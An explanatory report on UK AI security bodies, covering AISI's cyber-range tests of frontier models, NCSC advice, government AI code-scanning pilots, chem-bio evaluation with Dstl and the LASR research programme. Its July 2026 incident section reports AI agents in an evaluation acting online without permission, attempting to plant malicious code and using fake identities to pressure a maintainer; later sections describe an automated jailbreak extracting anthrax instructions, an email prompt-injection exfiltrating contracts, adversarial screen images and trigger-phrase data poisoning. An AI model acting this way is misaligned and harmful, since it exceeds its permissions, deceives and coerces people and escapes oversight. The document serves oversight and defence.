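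Other conditions made the task harder than a real attack might be. The network had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that many companies accumulate, and the models had no internet access or human help. AISI thinks better supporting software or a bigger budget could have improved their results. Haigh noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many live ones.

AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". They are a minimum for the models' abilities, since more help could only have improved the results, but not for the danger to a well-run company, where a security team, newer updates or a correctly configured router might have stopped the models. If GPT-5.6 Sol started from the same position, its failures suggest that the technical concessions were not enough on their own to make the range easy.

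Haigh wrote that the newest models could, and "perhaps likely" can, compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. This fits with his caution about hardened organisations, because many real networks are less well protected than Zero Energy. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, he expected such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time.

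Haigh's estimate depends on knowing how British organisations protect themselves, which AISI's test could not show. The NCSC learns this by helping companies after break-ins, when it finds out what the intruder did and why the defences failed. Haigh gave no figure for the share of networks at risk, so outsiders can't check his judgement, but he is better placed to make it than AISI's testers are.

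### How fast capability is growing

AISI measures progress in cyber capability partly by the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own. In December 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The estimate had fallen to about four months by 15 April 2026, when ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*.

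If task length doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year, compared with a factor of eight if it doubles every four months. In May, AISI reported that the doubling time had shortened and that recent models had exceeded its previous trends.

Ministers described this as a doubling of cyber capabilities, but AISI measured the length of the tasks models can complete, and a model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful to an attacker. AISI's estimates also come from what it calls a narrow set of cyber tasks, and its research on computing budgets showed that the limits it sets affect how fast the most capable models appear to improve. The four-month figure is good evidence of rapid growth, but it is not a fixed rate that can be used to calculate when a particular danger will arrive.

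Zero Energy can't be used to refine the figure. It differs from The Last Ones in its defences and design, so the time between the first success on each doesn't give a rate. The Zero Energy results do show that progress exceeded AISI's predictions, even though AISI had raised them throughout 2026, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, five months after Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones.

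AISI concluded that it had no evidence the acceleration would slow down, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will continue. But a forecaster whose past estimates have all been too low has reason to expect the next one to be too low as well.

The growth matters most to defenders once open-weight models gain similar skills. Developers of these models publish the trained model, so anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

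Haigh put the gap at four to six months and expected open models comparable to the Astra models during 2027. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, that would mean between January and March. AISI had been more cautious, warning that its measurements did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Haigh's date is reasonable for planning, but it assumes that the gap will hold for a kind of behaviour that AISI first saw in the Astra models.

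His projection also helps explain why AISI tests models in conditions that few attackers have today. The attackers the NCSC described in the autumn were using cheap models against familiar weaknesses. Zero Energy tested some of the strongest models available, without safeguards, on a network with no known way in. The results give defenders an early indication of what those attackers may be able to do next year.

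### Who did what

| Stage | AISI | NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Built the range with SpecterOps | Consultation only |
| Setting the defences | Built the range with SpecterOps | Helped to review the security architecture |
| Defining success | Set the goal for the models | Consultation only |
| Running the test | Ran and monitored the models | No direct role announced |
| Judging the result | Published a technical report and a summary | Published its own interpretation |

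"Consultation only" in the table means that AISI has said it consulted the NCSC on the series but has not described what the NCSC contributed at that stage. The NCSC may have suggested a research company as the target because hostile states steal commercial research, but AISI could just as easily have chosen one from press reports.

Some later accounts give the NCSC a larger part than AISI does. Cursdeguvernare.ro says the range was designed in collaboration with the NCSC, and TRT Haber refers to the OpenAI models as ones that the NCSC tested. AISI uses the phrase "in consultation with" for the ranges, but describes its post *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* as "authored in collaboration with" the NCSC. The difference suggests that AISI kept control of the ranges' design and took advice on it.

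The architecture review is the NCSC's most specific contribution on record. Diario TI, relying on another outlet's summary, reported that the NCSC's reviewers had found no complete route to the goal. If this third-hand account is right, the models found something that experienced government specialists had missed. But the comparison would be unfair to the reviewers, because they were checking a design, while the models could experiment for many hours on a working network that contained a configuration error.

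The NCSC also helped AISI run its cyber tests safely. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people and organisations during one of its evaluations. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, credits the NCSC with supporting the work that followed. AISI tightened limits on internet access, introduced live monitoring of tests and reassessed how it designs them. By that date, it could resume most of its evaluations.

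That support probably affected Zero Energy, which, according to Diario TI, AISI ran on GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. AISI had previously given agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, but it ran Zero Energy offline and monitored the models separately. Keeping the models offline made the test safer but a little less realistic. AISI has not disclosed whether the NCSC recommended that restriction.

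Even less is public about the other ranges in the series. AISI has acknowledged consulting the NCSC on them but has not described what the consultation involved. It could have been anything from a single meeting about a draft design to months of regular advice.

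## From test results to cyber defence

AISI independently assesses what models can do, and the NCSC then publishes practical guidance on how organisations can protect themselves. The UK Government set out this division of work in its April 2026 open letter to business leaders.

### Advice without enforcement

The NCSC is Britain's national technical authority for cyber security, which means government and industry look to it for expert judgement on how to secure systems. Its threat assessments combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. A company that follows NCSC guidance may therefore benefit from secret information without seeing any of it. Companies can ignore the guidance, because the NCSC cannot fine them or order them to change anything.

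The FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, issued a joint statement on frontier AI with the Bank of England and the Treasury. The three called the NCSC "the UK's technical cyber authority" and directed firms to its guidance. The statement was not meant to introduce new expectations, but a bank that neglects its cyber defences may still have to answer to the FCA under existing rules. The NCSC's advice therefore carries more weight in finance than in industries without such a regulator.

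Because advice and enforcement are kept apart, a company that has just been hacked can ask the NCSC for help without reporting itself to the body that might punish it. The NCSC needs these requests because much of what it knows about British networks comes from them.

Organisations also need someone to interpret AISI's results. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so its failure was poor evidence about how well it could attack the machinery. A power station manager who didn't know this might have been wrongly reassured.

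### What the December results support

Peter Haigh of the NCSC published advice alongside the Zero Energy results. He acknowledged that none of the recommendations were new, Infosecurity Magazine reported, but wrote that the change was in "the urgency with which these need to be implemented and assured".

The results give the most support to Haigh's advice on risk assessments. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security. An analysis from 2025 might assume that only a skilled team could take over a hardened network, but the Astra models did it alone, though nobody was defending the network. Even an analysis from last summer could be out of date, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, was still one of the models AISI was testing in July.

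Haigh also advised organisations to disconnect services that don't need the internet, to keep track of what is connected and who owns it, and to put systems behind an identity check or a company's private network. Zero Energy did not test any of this, because a wrongly configured router let the models in. The NCSC's own incident data is better evidence for the advice, since internet-facing software is one of the main ways intruders get in. The test makes the advice more urgent, because an intruder with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could do more damage once inside.

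His advice to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days, is also only indirectly connected to the test. Zero Energy lacked recent security updates, but AISI did not publish a comparison with a fully updated copy, so the results don't show how much the updates would have helped. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had already argued for speed. He expected the pressure to install updates quickly to grow as AI made weaknesses easier to find, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

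Few organisations will find it easy to fix weaknesses quickly. In October, Narayan said the government's central monitoring service had cut the time this takes from 50 days to eight, Infosecurity Magazine reported. That is a large improvement, but fixes still take days rather than hours. A hurried update can also break the service it is meant to protect, so a hospital, for example, has reason to test updates first.

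Haigh also lists continuous monitoring. Zero Energy had no security team, so it provided no evidence of how well monitoring works. AISI still considered monitoring an important barrier. In the passage Mathur quoted, its researchers noted that a real attacker would need to "avoid or outpace" anyone watching the network.

The monitoring has to be continuous because an attack can run overnight. If GPT-6.2 Astra began a typical run at six in the evening, it would finish at about half past nine the next morning, and its fastest run would finish before midnight. A company whose security staff work only office hours could miss the whole attack, even if every step set off an alert.

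Haigh also wanted organisations to be able to isolate and recover a compromised system while keeping critical services running. The models reached the research network even though it was separate from the others, but the router error makes this weak evidence about how much separation helps. The reason to plan for recovery is the damage that real attacks do.

Haigh thinks owners should take old systems offline if nobody can scan, update or monitor them, and should assume until then that an attacker may already be inside. Zero Energy had no such systems. A model that can defeat a network without them would probably do at least as well against a network that has them, but AISI did not test this.

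The rest of the list is basic security: passkeys where possible and a second login check elsewhere, protected administrator accounts, tested backups and practice in responding to attacks. A passkey replaces a password with a secret stored on the user's device. In April, the NCSC had recommended that consumers use passkeys by default. The test did not cover phishing, which passkeys help to prevent, or show whether backups help, because the models' goal was not to destroy data. The evidence on administrator accounts is mixed. The models succeeded even though the company's administrators had a dedicated computer, but AISI had turned off a Windows protection for stored credentials.

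Most of the list is standing advice. Horne had already recommended reducing exposure, updating quickly and monitoring for attacks, and the UK Government told businesses in April that the steps for defending against AI-driven threats were the same as for traditional ones. *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, from the NI Cyber Security Centre, also advises preparing and testing a response plan. Help Net Security noted that Haigh's recommendations largely match those of CISA, the US cyber agency.

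AISI's results do affect which of these measures deserve the most attention. Updates fix only the weaknesses that the software's maker knows about, and the Astra models devised new techniques during the test. Monitoring, isolation and reducing exposure can help even against a weakness that only the attacker knows about, because they don't require defenders to know about it in advance.

### Joint publications

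AISI and the NCSC have also published advice together. Their first known joint piece examined whether AI companies could deal with bypasses, which are ways around a model's safeguards, the way software companies deal with security flaws. AISI announced it on 2 September 2025 in *From bugs to bypasses*.

Software companies know they won't find every flaw before release, so many invite outsiders to report any they discover, and some pay a reward, known as a bug bounty. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that AISI and the NCSC saw the new bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic as a useful way to reduce the risk from safeguard bypasses. The argument is that someone will eventually find a bypass, and the company can respond only if it hears about it.

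According to Professional Security, the NCSC contributed its own research and its toolkit for handling reports of software flaws. AISI contributed its experience of evaluating the safeguards of frontier models and helping to judge a public competition in which participants tried to make AI agents misbehave. Together they suggested good practice for reporting and bounty schemes, but warned that a company without sound processes might mishandle the reports it received.

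The comparison with software has limits. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code and confirm that the flaw has gone, but an AI company that blocks one bypass may find that a slightly different version still works. If the model's weights are public, the company also can't update the copies that people have already downloaded. Reporting schemes therefore work better for models that a company runs on its own computers than for open-weight models.

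AISI and the NCSC published *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* on the NCSC's website in the spring of 2026, shortly before AISI reported its results for Mythos Preview. According to AISI, it covers using AI to strengthen systems before an attack, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. The two bodies hoped organisations could prepare early enough to keep an advantage over attackers as models improve.

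Defenders can give a model their own source code, network plans and activity records, which is an advantage over outside attackers, who usually have to discover how a system works. But defenders have a harder task after finding a weakness, because they must fix it without interrupting the service. Automated response carries the most obvious risk of the three uses, because a model could mistake a routine payment run for an attack and shut it down.

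In April, the UK Government also called on leading AI companies to help it build AI-powered cyber defences.

### Frontier models on government code

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) led the first pilot, a month of weekly, in-person hackathons. Teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search public code for weaknesses. The UK government reported 407 findings in June, at a cost of £13,000 in model usage fees. That is about £32 per finding, excluding staff time spent checking them.

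The government encourages departments to publish new source code by default. Public code was a convenient place to start because departments had checked it before publication and could share it with AI companies with little further review. But anyone can examine it, including attackers with the same models.

The teams built their own tools. One team passed each codebase through six AI agents, each of which checked the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent rated a finding as less serious after discovering a backup mechanism. People then examined the results and removed false alarms. Another team ran ordinary scanning software first and gave the results to a model, which looked for ways to combine several small weaknesses into an attack.

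The most serious published example would have let an outsider run code on an automated system connected to an important digital service. The attacker could then have tried to steal the system's credentials. The government fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, the government's account of the pilot, is more cautious than some later descriptions. Departments already knew about some of the weaknesses found and had contained them by other means. The teams also learned that models produce possible findings much faster than people can check them. A department with too few security staff could end up with a long list of warnings and no better protection.

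By October the figure had grown to over a thousand potential vulnerabilities, which the government claimed two pilots had helped to identify and fix (WAM, 2026). CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* reports that on 1 December a spokesperson for the culture department put the number at more than 1,300 across 18 departments and called the programme Project Dromos. *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026) gives the exact total from parliamentary documents as 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code.

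If that total includes the 407 from the hackathons, the second pilot accounts for 945. The number that departments have fixed is less clear. The October announcement linked the pilots to finding and fixing all the weaknesses, but the December spokesperson confirmed only that the critical ones had all gone. No public breakdown shows how many of the rest needed fixing.

The NCSC had a more formal part in the first pilot than AISI. It was a partner in GC3, which led the pilot, and both bodies sent specialists to work with the teams. AISI's research on how to organise models for code scanning matched the teams' finding that a well-designed process mattered more than the choice of model. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the GC3 study as "done in collaboration with AISI". The government has not published who did which tasks, but the departments were responsible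 for validating and fixing the weaknesses.

Even less is known about their work on the second pilot. GC3 planned to include more departments, more models and private code, and announced that AISI and the NCSC would stay involved. The later announcements give totals without describing either body's contribution, so they don't justify crediting AISI with finding the 1,352 vulnerabilities.

The government is now spending another £24 million to extend AI-powered defences to more systems. On 30 November, the day before the spokesperson's comments, Burnham said there were signs that attackers had used AI in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and ordered a review of government cyber defences. Searching code for flaws can't stop every kind of attack, such as one by an intruder who uses a stolen account, so the attack on the department does not show that the pilots failed. For the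 same reason, a count of vulnerabilities is a poor measure of how safe the government is.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI had a security failure in late July, when AI agents in a cyber evaluation acted on the live internet without permission. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the person who ran it.

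AISI ran the evaluation 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs, according to Cyber Daily. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes most of them to an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a couple to one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI said in its technical report that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Incident Report*).

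According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to see what they could do. Because they already had internet access, the agents did not need to break out of a sealed test. AISI also had not told them explicitly what they were forbidden to do online, which Pinsent Masons listed among the factors AISI thought might have contributed to the incident. Earlier that month, AISI had published an account of using models to find configuration errors on its research platform. Such a check would not have prevented the incident, because the internet access was intentional.

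The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's staff did not discover it until 28 July, up to three days later. They opened an investigation within an hour. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, and on 23 October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

The NCSC responded in August with a statement from Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer. He called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and clear plans for responding to unexpected behaviour. "Relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough," he added. The statement did not name AISI or any company. It was about "recent incidents" in general, which had also involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests.

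Whitehouse's advice applied directly to AISI, which had discovered the problem late and introduced live monitoring only afterwards. He did not criticise the companies by name while sparing AISI. The published wording contains no evidence that the NCSC treated AISI, its partner, more gently than anyone else.

The NCSC had reasons to be gentle about AISI's mistakes. It advises AISI on cyber ranges, publishes guidance with it and shares its interest in keeping the tests going. A blunt account could also have embarrassed the government they both belong to. The NCSC then helped AISI make its testing safer, so if it judges those tests later, it will partly be judging its own advice.

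The NCSC's technical advice can still be sound despite this. A partner knows the system better than an outsider does, and AISI's staff may be more willing to admit mistakes to a partner. But a body with no stake in the answer should review whether AISI acted responsibly. AISI's 35-page technical report gives outsiders a good deal to examine, but neither AISI nor the NCSC has published what the NCSC recommended or whether AISI accepted all of it.

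The government's plans may not fill this gap. Ministers are considering a duty to report serious AI incidents and near misses, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned in IT Pro that it might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack. That would leave out AI companies and probably AISI. AISI's experience in July will be useful in its joint project with the NCSC on containing incidents with AI agents, but the project gives the two bodies another shared interest in how the public judges what happened.

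## Dstl and the testing of chemical and biological capabilities

When a model attacked Zero Energy, AISI could check by computer whether it had obtained the administrator's scrambled password. AISI has no such simple check for a model's advice on making a biological weapon, because nobody is going to build the weapon to test it. It has to rely on expert opinion, indirect experiments and the government's existing knowledge of such weapons, and Dstl could help with all three. Ministers announced in February 2025 that AISI and Dstl would work together, but there is very little public evidence of what followed.

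### Why a model's help is hard to judge

Dual-use science is scientific knowledge that can be used for peaceful purposes or for weapons. Virologists, for example, recreate viruses in the laboratory to study them and develop vaccines, but someone could use the same skill to start an outbreak. A correct answer from a model is therefore not a fault in itself, so AISI has to work out how much it would help someone with bad intentions, compared with what they could already find elsewhere.

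A university biologist can spot a mistake in a model's account of an ordinary experiment, but is less likely to know where attempts to make a weapon tend to fail. Knowing this can matter more than how impressive the model's answers are.

Suppose a weapons project has four stages. The attackers have a 90% chance of getting through each of the first three but only a 5% chance at the last, so their overall chance is about 3.6%. If a model raises their chance at one of the easy stages to 99%, their overall chance rises to only about 4%. If it instead raises their chance at the hard stage to 25%, their overall chance rises to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but a tester who doesn't know which stage is hard could easily treat the two kinds of help as equally dangerous.

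Once AISI knows which stage is hard, it has a reason not to publish its test, because an attacker could learn from the questions where to concentrate. A marking guide would help an attacker even more. AISI says its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods. Outsiders may therefore see a score without being able to check the questions.

Getting past a model's safeguards is a different task from judging whether its advice would work. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them instructions. This showed that the safeguards could fail, but the newspaper did not report whether anyone had checked that the instructions would work.

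### What Dstl has

Dstl's scientists at Porton Down need to know how a dangerous agent behaves so that they can design a detector or a treatment. That knowledge is also useful for judging an AI model's advice about the agent.

Dstl is also much larger than AISI. In 2023/24, it delivered more than £1 billion of science and technology, £526 million of it through its own work and the rest through industry and universities. That £526 million was about eight times AISI's annual funding in 2026, although only part of the work concerned chemical and biological threats.

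The government is spending £580 million on a new laboratory at Porton Down for research into protection against biological threats, according to its July 2026 progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*. Dstl leads the UK Microbial Forensics Consortium, a group of laboratories that develops ways to investigate suspicious organisms, including ways to tell whether someone has engineered them. The consortium completed a computer-based exercise with Canada's public health agency in detecting genetic engineering. Dstl has also commissioned AI tools for this work. Scientists who can recognise an engineered organism are probably well placed to judge an AI model's advice on engineering one.

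### What ministers announced

The government described the partnership in three ways within ten days. Kyle gave the most specific description in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, presenting it as a response to security risks that needed immediate action. The UK government's press release from the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, was broader. Kyle (2025) gave the third description in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament.

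| Document | Date | Purpose of the work with Dstl |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 14 February 2025 | "to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of frontier AI" |
| Press release | 14 February 2025 | "to assess the risks posed by frontier AI" |
| Written statement | 24 February 2025 | No separate purpose; Dstl is one of several partners on serious security risks |

Only the speech limits the partnership to science. The wording of the press release could also cover cyber attacks or systems that escape human control. In the written statement, Kyle listed Dstl, LASR and the national security community as partners in AISI's work on weapons, cyber attacks and crime, but did not give Dstl a separate task.

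The differences may just be loose drafting. The speech is probably the best guide to what Kyle intended, because it is the most specific. But the written statement is the version he gave to Parliament, and it commits AISI and Dstl to the least.

None of the three specifies a budget, start date, number of staff or lead body. The collaboration with the Home Office, announced at the same time, did come with a new team at AISI.

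AISI was already testing chemical and biological capabilities before the announcement, and published a first account of those tests in May 2024. Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists AISI and Dstl among LASR's partners in November 2024, so the two probably had some contact before Kyle's speech.

In his speech, Kyle also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country. He said the government could not discuss those results publicly but would share them with allies. If AISI does joint work with Dstl, some of it may be secret for similar reasons.

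### What AISI has found

AISI's main public account of this testing is its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Until then, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Computer Weekly reported that some models now outperformed PhD-level researchers in tests of biological and chemical knowledge. Kyle had said in February that models first reached PhD level on such questions in 2024. AISI also found that AI agents with tools such as web search were becoming more useful for parts of biological design and could automate some of them, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK.

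A high score in a knowledge test is weak evidence of danger because laboratory work also takes practical skill, so AISI's studies of novices are more informative. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with an AI model and the internet as with the internet alone. It also reports that AISI tested this in a wet lab, where people handle real biological or chemical material. AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help.

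How much an increase of "almost five times" matters depends on the starting point. If 2% of people could write a feasible plan using the internet alone, just under 10% could with AI, and if 15% could, the figure with AI would be nearly 75%. A person with a good plan would still have to get the materials and carry it out without being caught. But these results come from models available in 2025, and newer ones may well help more. The government planned to publish a second trends report, including further results on biology, by July 2027.

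AISI has its own specialists for this research. Its job advert *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which closed in September 2026, describes a team of virologists, bacteriologists, biosecurity experts, behavioural scientists and machine learning researchers. AISI expected to expand the team's tests greatly over the following year and to work more closely with AI companies, the biotechnology industry and the security services.

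The new scientist would study specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins, and technical safeguards for them. One task is to find out whether promising computer results hold up in real experiments. A model may propose a protein that scores well in a simulation but does not work in a test tube, so AISI could overestimate the danger if it relied on simulations alone.

### What Dstl could supply

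Dstl's scientists could mark the answers that AISI collects from models and volunteers. To keep the marking fair, AISI could withhold who had used AI. AISI lists expert review among its methods in the advert, but no public document names Dstl's staff as reviewers. AISI has its own virologists and bacteriologists and can do much of this without Dstl, but a second opinion from people who work on defence against weapons would still be valuable.

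AISI listed experience at Dstl as desirable for the post, along with experience at universities, health bodies, biotechnology firms and AI companies. A former Dstl scientist could bring some of the laboratory's expertise to AISI without any formal cooperation between the two.

**Laboratory trials.** AISI's use of wet labs is well documented. The advert also mentions "external wet-lab collaborations", but doesn't name the laboratories. Most such trials probably don't need Dstl's secure laboratories at Porton Down, because volunteers can work with harmless material to show whether a model improves their laboratory skills. Porton Down would be more useful if trained scientists had to check a claim about a dangerous agent. There is no public evidence that such a trial has taken place, though the government would have good reason to keep the results secret.

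AISI would find Dstl's secret knowledge of what is difficult about chemical and biological weapons the hardest part of its contribution to replace. A Dstl scientist could pick out the five most important questions from fifty drafts without explaining why. AISI would get a better test, and fewer people would need to see the secret information behind it.

The evidence for this kind of help is indirect. Like the earlier post on the same team, this one required DV, so the work probably involves highly classified material. That material could come from Dstl, but also from an intelligence agency or another part of the Ministry of Defence. In 2025, AISI ran exercises and briefings with unnamed "national security partners".

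The UK government's July 2026 progress report on biological security mentions AISI's trends report in a part led by DSIT, and Dstl's forensic work in a part led by the Ministry of Defence. It does not describe any project that AISI and Dstl did together, although the government warns in a footnote that some work must stay secret for national security reasons.

None of these documents mentions a joint study, a contract or an exchange of staff between AISI and Dstl, though procurement records or unpublished files may contain evidence of one. The simplest explanation is that Dstl's scientists have given AISI informal advice, which would need no contract and might never lead to a publication. But the two may also have done substantial secret work, or little may have come of Kyle's promise.

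### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab. It will be an independent non-profit body with £100 million of public money, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab will begin by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised the lab up to £200 million worth of computing power, credits for using their models, access to those models and technical help. None of this support is cash, so the lab can't use it to pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will also work with the lab.

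AISI tests whether models could help someone cause harm, while the lab will mainly use models to protect people from disease and attack. The two tasks overlap because a scientist who uses a powerful model to design treatments will also learn how it could help an attacker. AISI would benefit from this knowledge, but the government has not announced any arrangement for the lab to share it.

The Cabinet Office gave AISI no role in the lab. It mentioned the institute only as a comparison, saying that the lab would attract similar technical talent and have enough autonomy to move quickly. The Straits Times listed the lab's £100 million separately from the extra £120 million for AISI, so the lab's funding did not come out of that increase.

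Dstl is named as part of the wider National AI Biosecurity Initiative, alongside the UK Health Security Agency and the Animal and Plant Health Agency. The initiative has £165 million, of which £65 million is for work outside the AI Biosecurity Lab to detect threats and develop treatments, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The government has not announced what Dstl will do or how much of this money it will receive.

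Dstl will probably use some of the lab's tools, because the lab is meant to support Britain's national biosecurity centres and the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* includes Dstl among them, along with the same two agencies. Dstl therefore has a clearer public role in using AI against biological threats than in testing AI models with AISI.

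## The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a government-funded programme in which universities and companies study how to protect AI systems from attack. The government listed AISI as a partner when LASR launched, but four other organisations do most of the publicly announced work.

### Money and partners

Cabinet minister Pat McFadden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, announced LASR on 25 November 2024 at the NATO Cyber Defence Conference in London. He said the lab would "assess the impact of AI on our national security" (LASR, 2024). The trade press article *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* (2024) called the official announcement "somewhat vague".

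The government's first contribution was £8.22 million from the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for national security work across departments. That is about an eighth of AISI's annual funding, but it isn't clear how many years the money had to cover. Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research* describes the funding model as "catalytic", meaning that public money pays for the first projects in the hope that companies will then add money of their own.

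Horton (2024) reported in *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security* that work began in December 2024. Plexal's *LASR work commences* sets out what each of the four delivery partners was to do.

| Delivery partner | Task in LASR |
|---|---|
| Plexal, an innovation company in London | Bring in companies and help turn research into products |
| University of Oxford | Train ten doctoral students; study AI supply chains and how well countries are prepared for cyber threats |
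| Alan Turing Institute | Find weaknesses in AI models and signs of interference; study safeguards against malicious use |
| Queen's University Belfast | Run a centre where academics and companies work on AI and cyber security |

The ten students are spread across computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics and statistics, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*. At an assumed cost of £40,000 each per year for four years, they would take up £1.6 million, about a fifth of the £8.22 million in initial funding. This suggests that the funding is small for four organisations to share.

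Cisco, which makes networking and security equipment, was the first technology company to join LASR. McFadden announced this at CYBERUK, the government's cyber security conference, in May 2025. Plexal describes the arrangement as a collaboration between LASR, Cisco, GCHQ and the NCSC on research and demonstration projects in the north-west of England.

That summer, Cisco also supported *Building Trustworthy AI*, a ten-week programme for small companies. It offered them funding, mentoring, a secure place to test their products and a workspace in London. The companies could work on ways for AI agents to identify one another, or on protecting the computers that run AI or the data it uses. Plexal expected them to build and test new products by the end of October.

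There is little evidence that LASR has attracted private money. Cisco promises expertise and collaboration in *Strengthening AI Security* but doesn't mention a sum. Companies have more reason to pay for research that leads to a product than for research that exposes faults in what they already sell. Demand for such products is also weak. In *Director GCHQ joins LASR roundtable on resilience and commercial potential*, Plexal acknowledges that few organisations have adopted AI security tools and suggests that governments could help by buying them.

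LASR's other programmes include LASR Validate, in which the company Pytilia worked on protecting the feedback that people give to AI systems, according to Plexal's *AI security isn’t a niche concern*. If a system learns from its users' corrections, an attacker can teach it mistakes by submitting false corrections. LASR has also advertised a call for work on AI supply chains with a deadline of July 2026, but the date may be unreliable because LASR's website has contained placeholder text. It is unclear how much public money LASR has received since the first £8.22 million.

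### Securing AI and testing its dangers

Plexal defines AI security as defending AI models, and the systems built around them, against adversaries who want to steal data, disrupt a service or cause damage. In most of its tests of dangerous capabilities, AISI treats the AI system as a possible weapon rather than as the target of an attack.

LASR studies problems such as a stranger getting a bank's customer-service model to reveal other people's balances. If the stranger instead used a different model to plan how to break into the bank's network, AISI would want to know how much that model helped.

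Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the other. Even if a developer protected a model perfectly from outsiders, its legitimate users might still be able to make a weapon with it. A simple model that sorts invoices wouldn't help a terrorist, but a fraudster might easily trick it into approving a fake invoice.

The NCSC has published a framework for attacks on machine learning systems. It separates attacks that exploit weaknesses in the models from ordinary cyber attacks, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*. For example, some antivirus programs use AI to recognise malicious software, and an attacker can alter a malicious program until the AI no longer recognises it. Researchers at Queen's University Belfast are trying to make these detectors harder to fool.

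The division between the two bodies is less clear in practice. LASR says its purpose covers "threats to and from AI", and much of AISI's work could come under threats from AI. AISI also attacks models when it tests their safeguards. The New York Times reported in spring 2026 that AISI's testers had taken about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. They attacked the model to learn whether criminals could use it to do harm. The Alan Turing Institute's work for LASR on safeguards against malicious use could involve very similar experiments.

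No published rule divides the cases in between, but the stated aims of the two bodies suggest where each would go.

An office worker asks an AI agent to summarise her emails. One of them contains hidden text telling the agent to send her latest contracts to an outside address. The agent mistakes this for an instruction from her and sends the contracts using the access she gave it, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password. This kind of attack belongs with LASR because the agent's owner is the victim and the remedy is a more secure agent.

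However, AISI has funded work on the same problem. *MIP against Agent* (2025) is about doctored images that, when they appear on a computer's screen, can make an AI agent operating the computer follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. One of the researchers, Adel Bibi, had an AISI grant, and the acknowledgements do not mention LASR.

An attacker can poison a model's training data by slipping in documents that make the model behave normally until its input contains a secret trigger phrase. LASR is also the best fit for this kind of attack, because Oxford studies AI supply chains and the Alan Turing Institute looks for interference in models.

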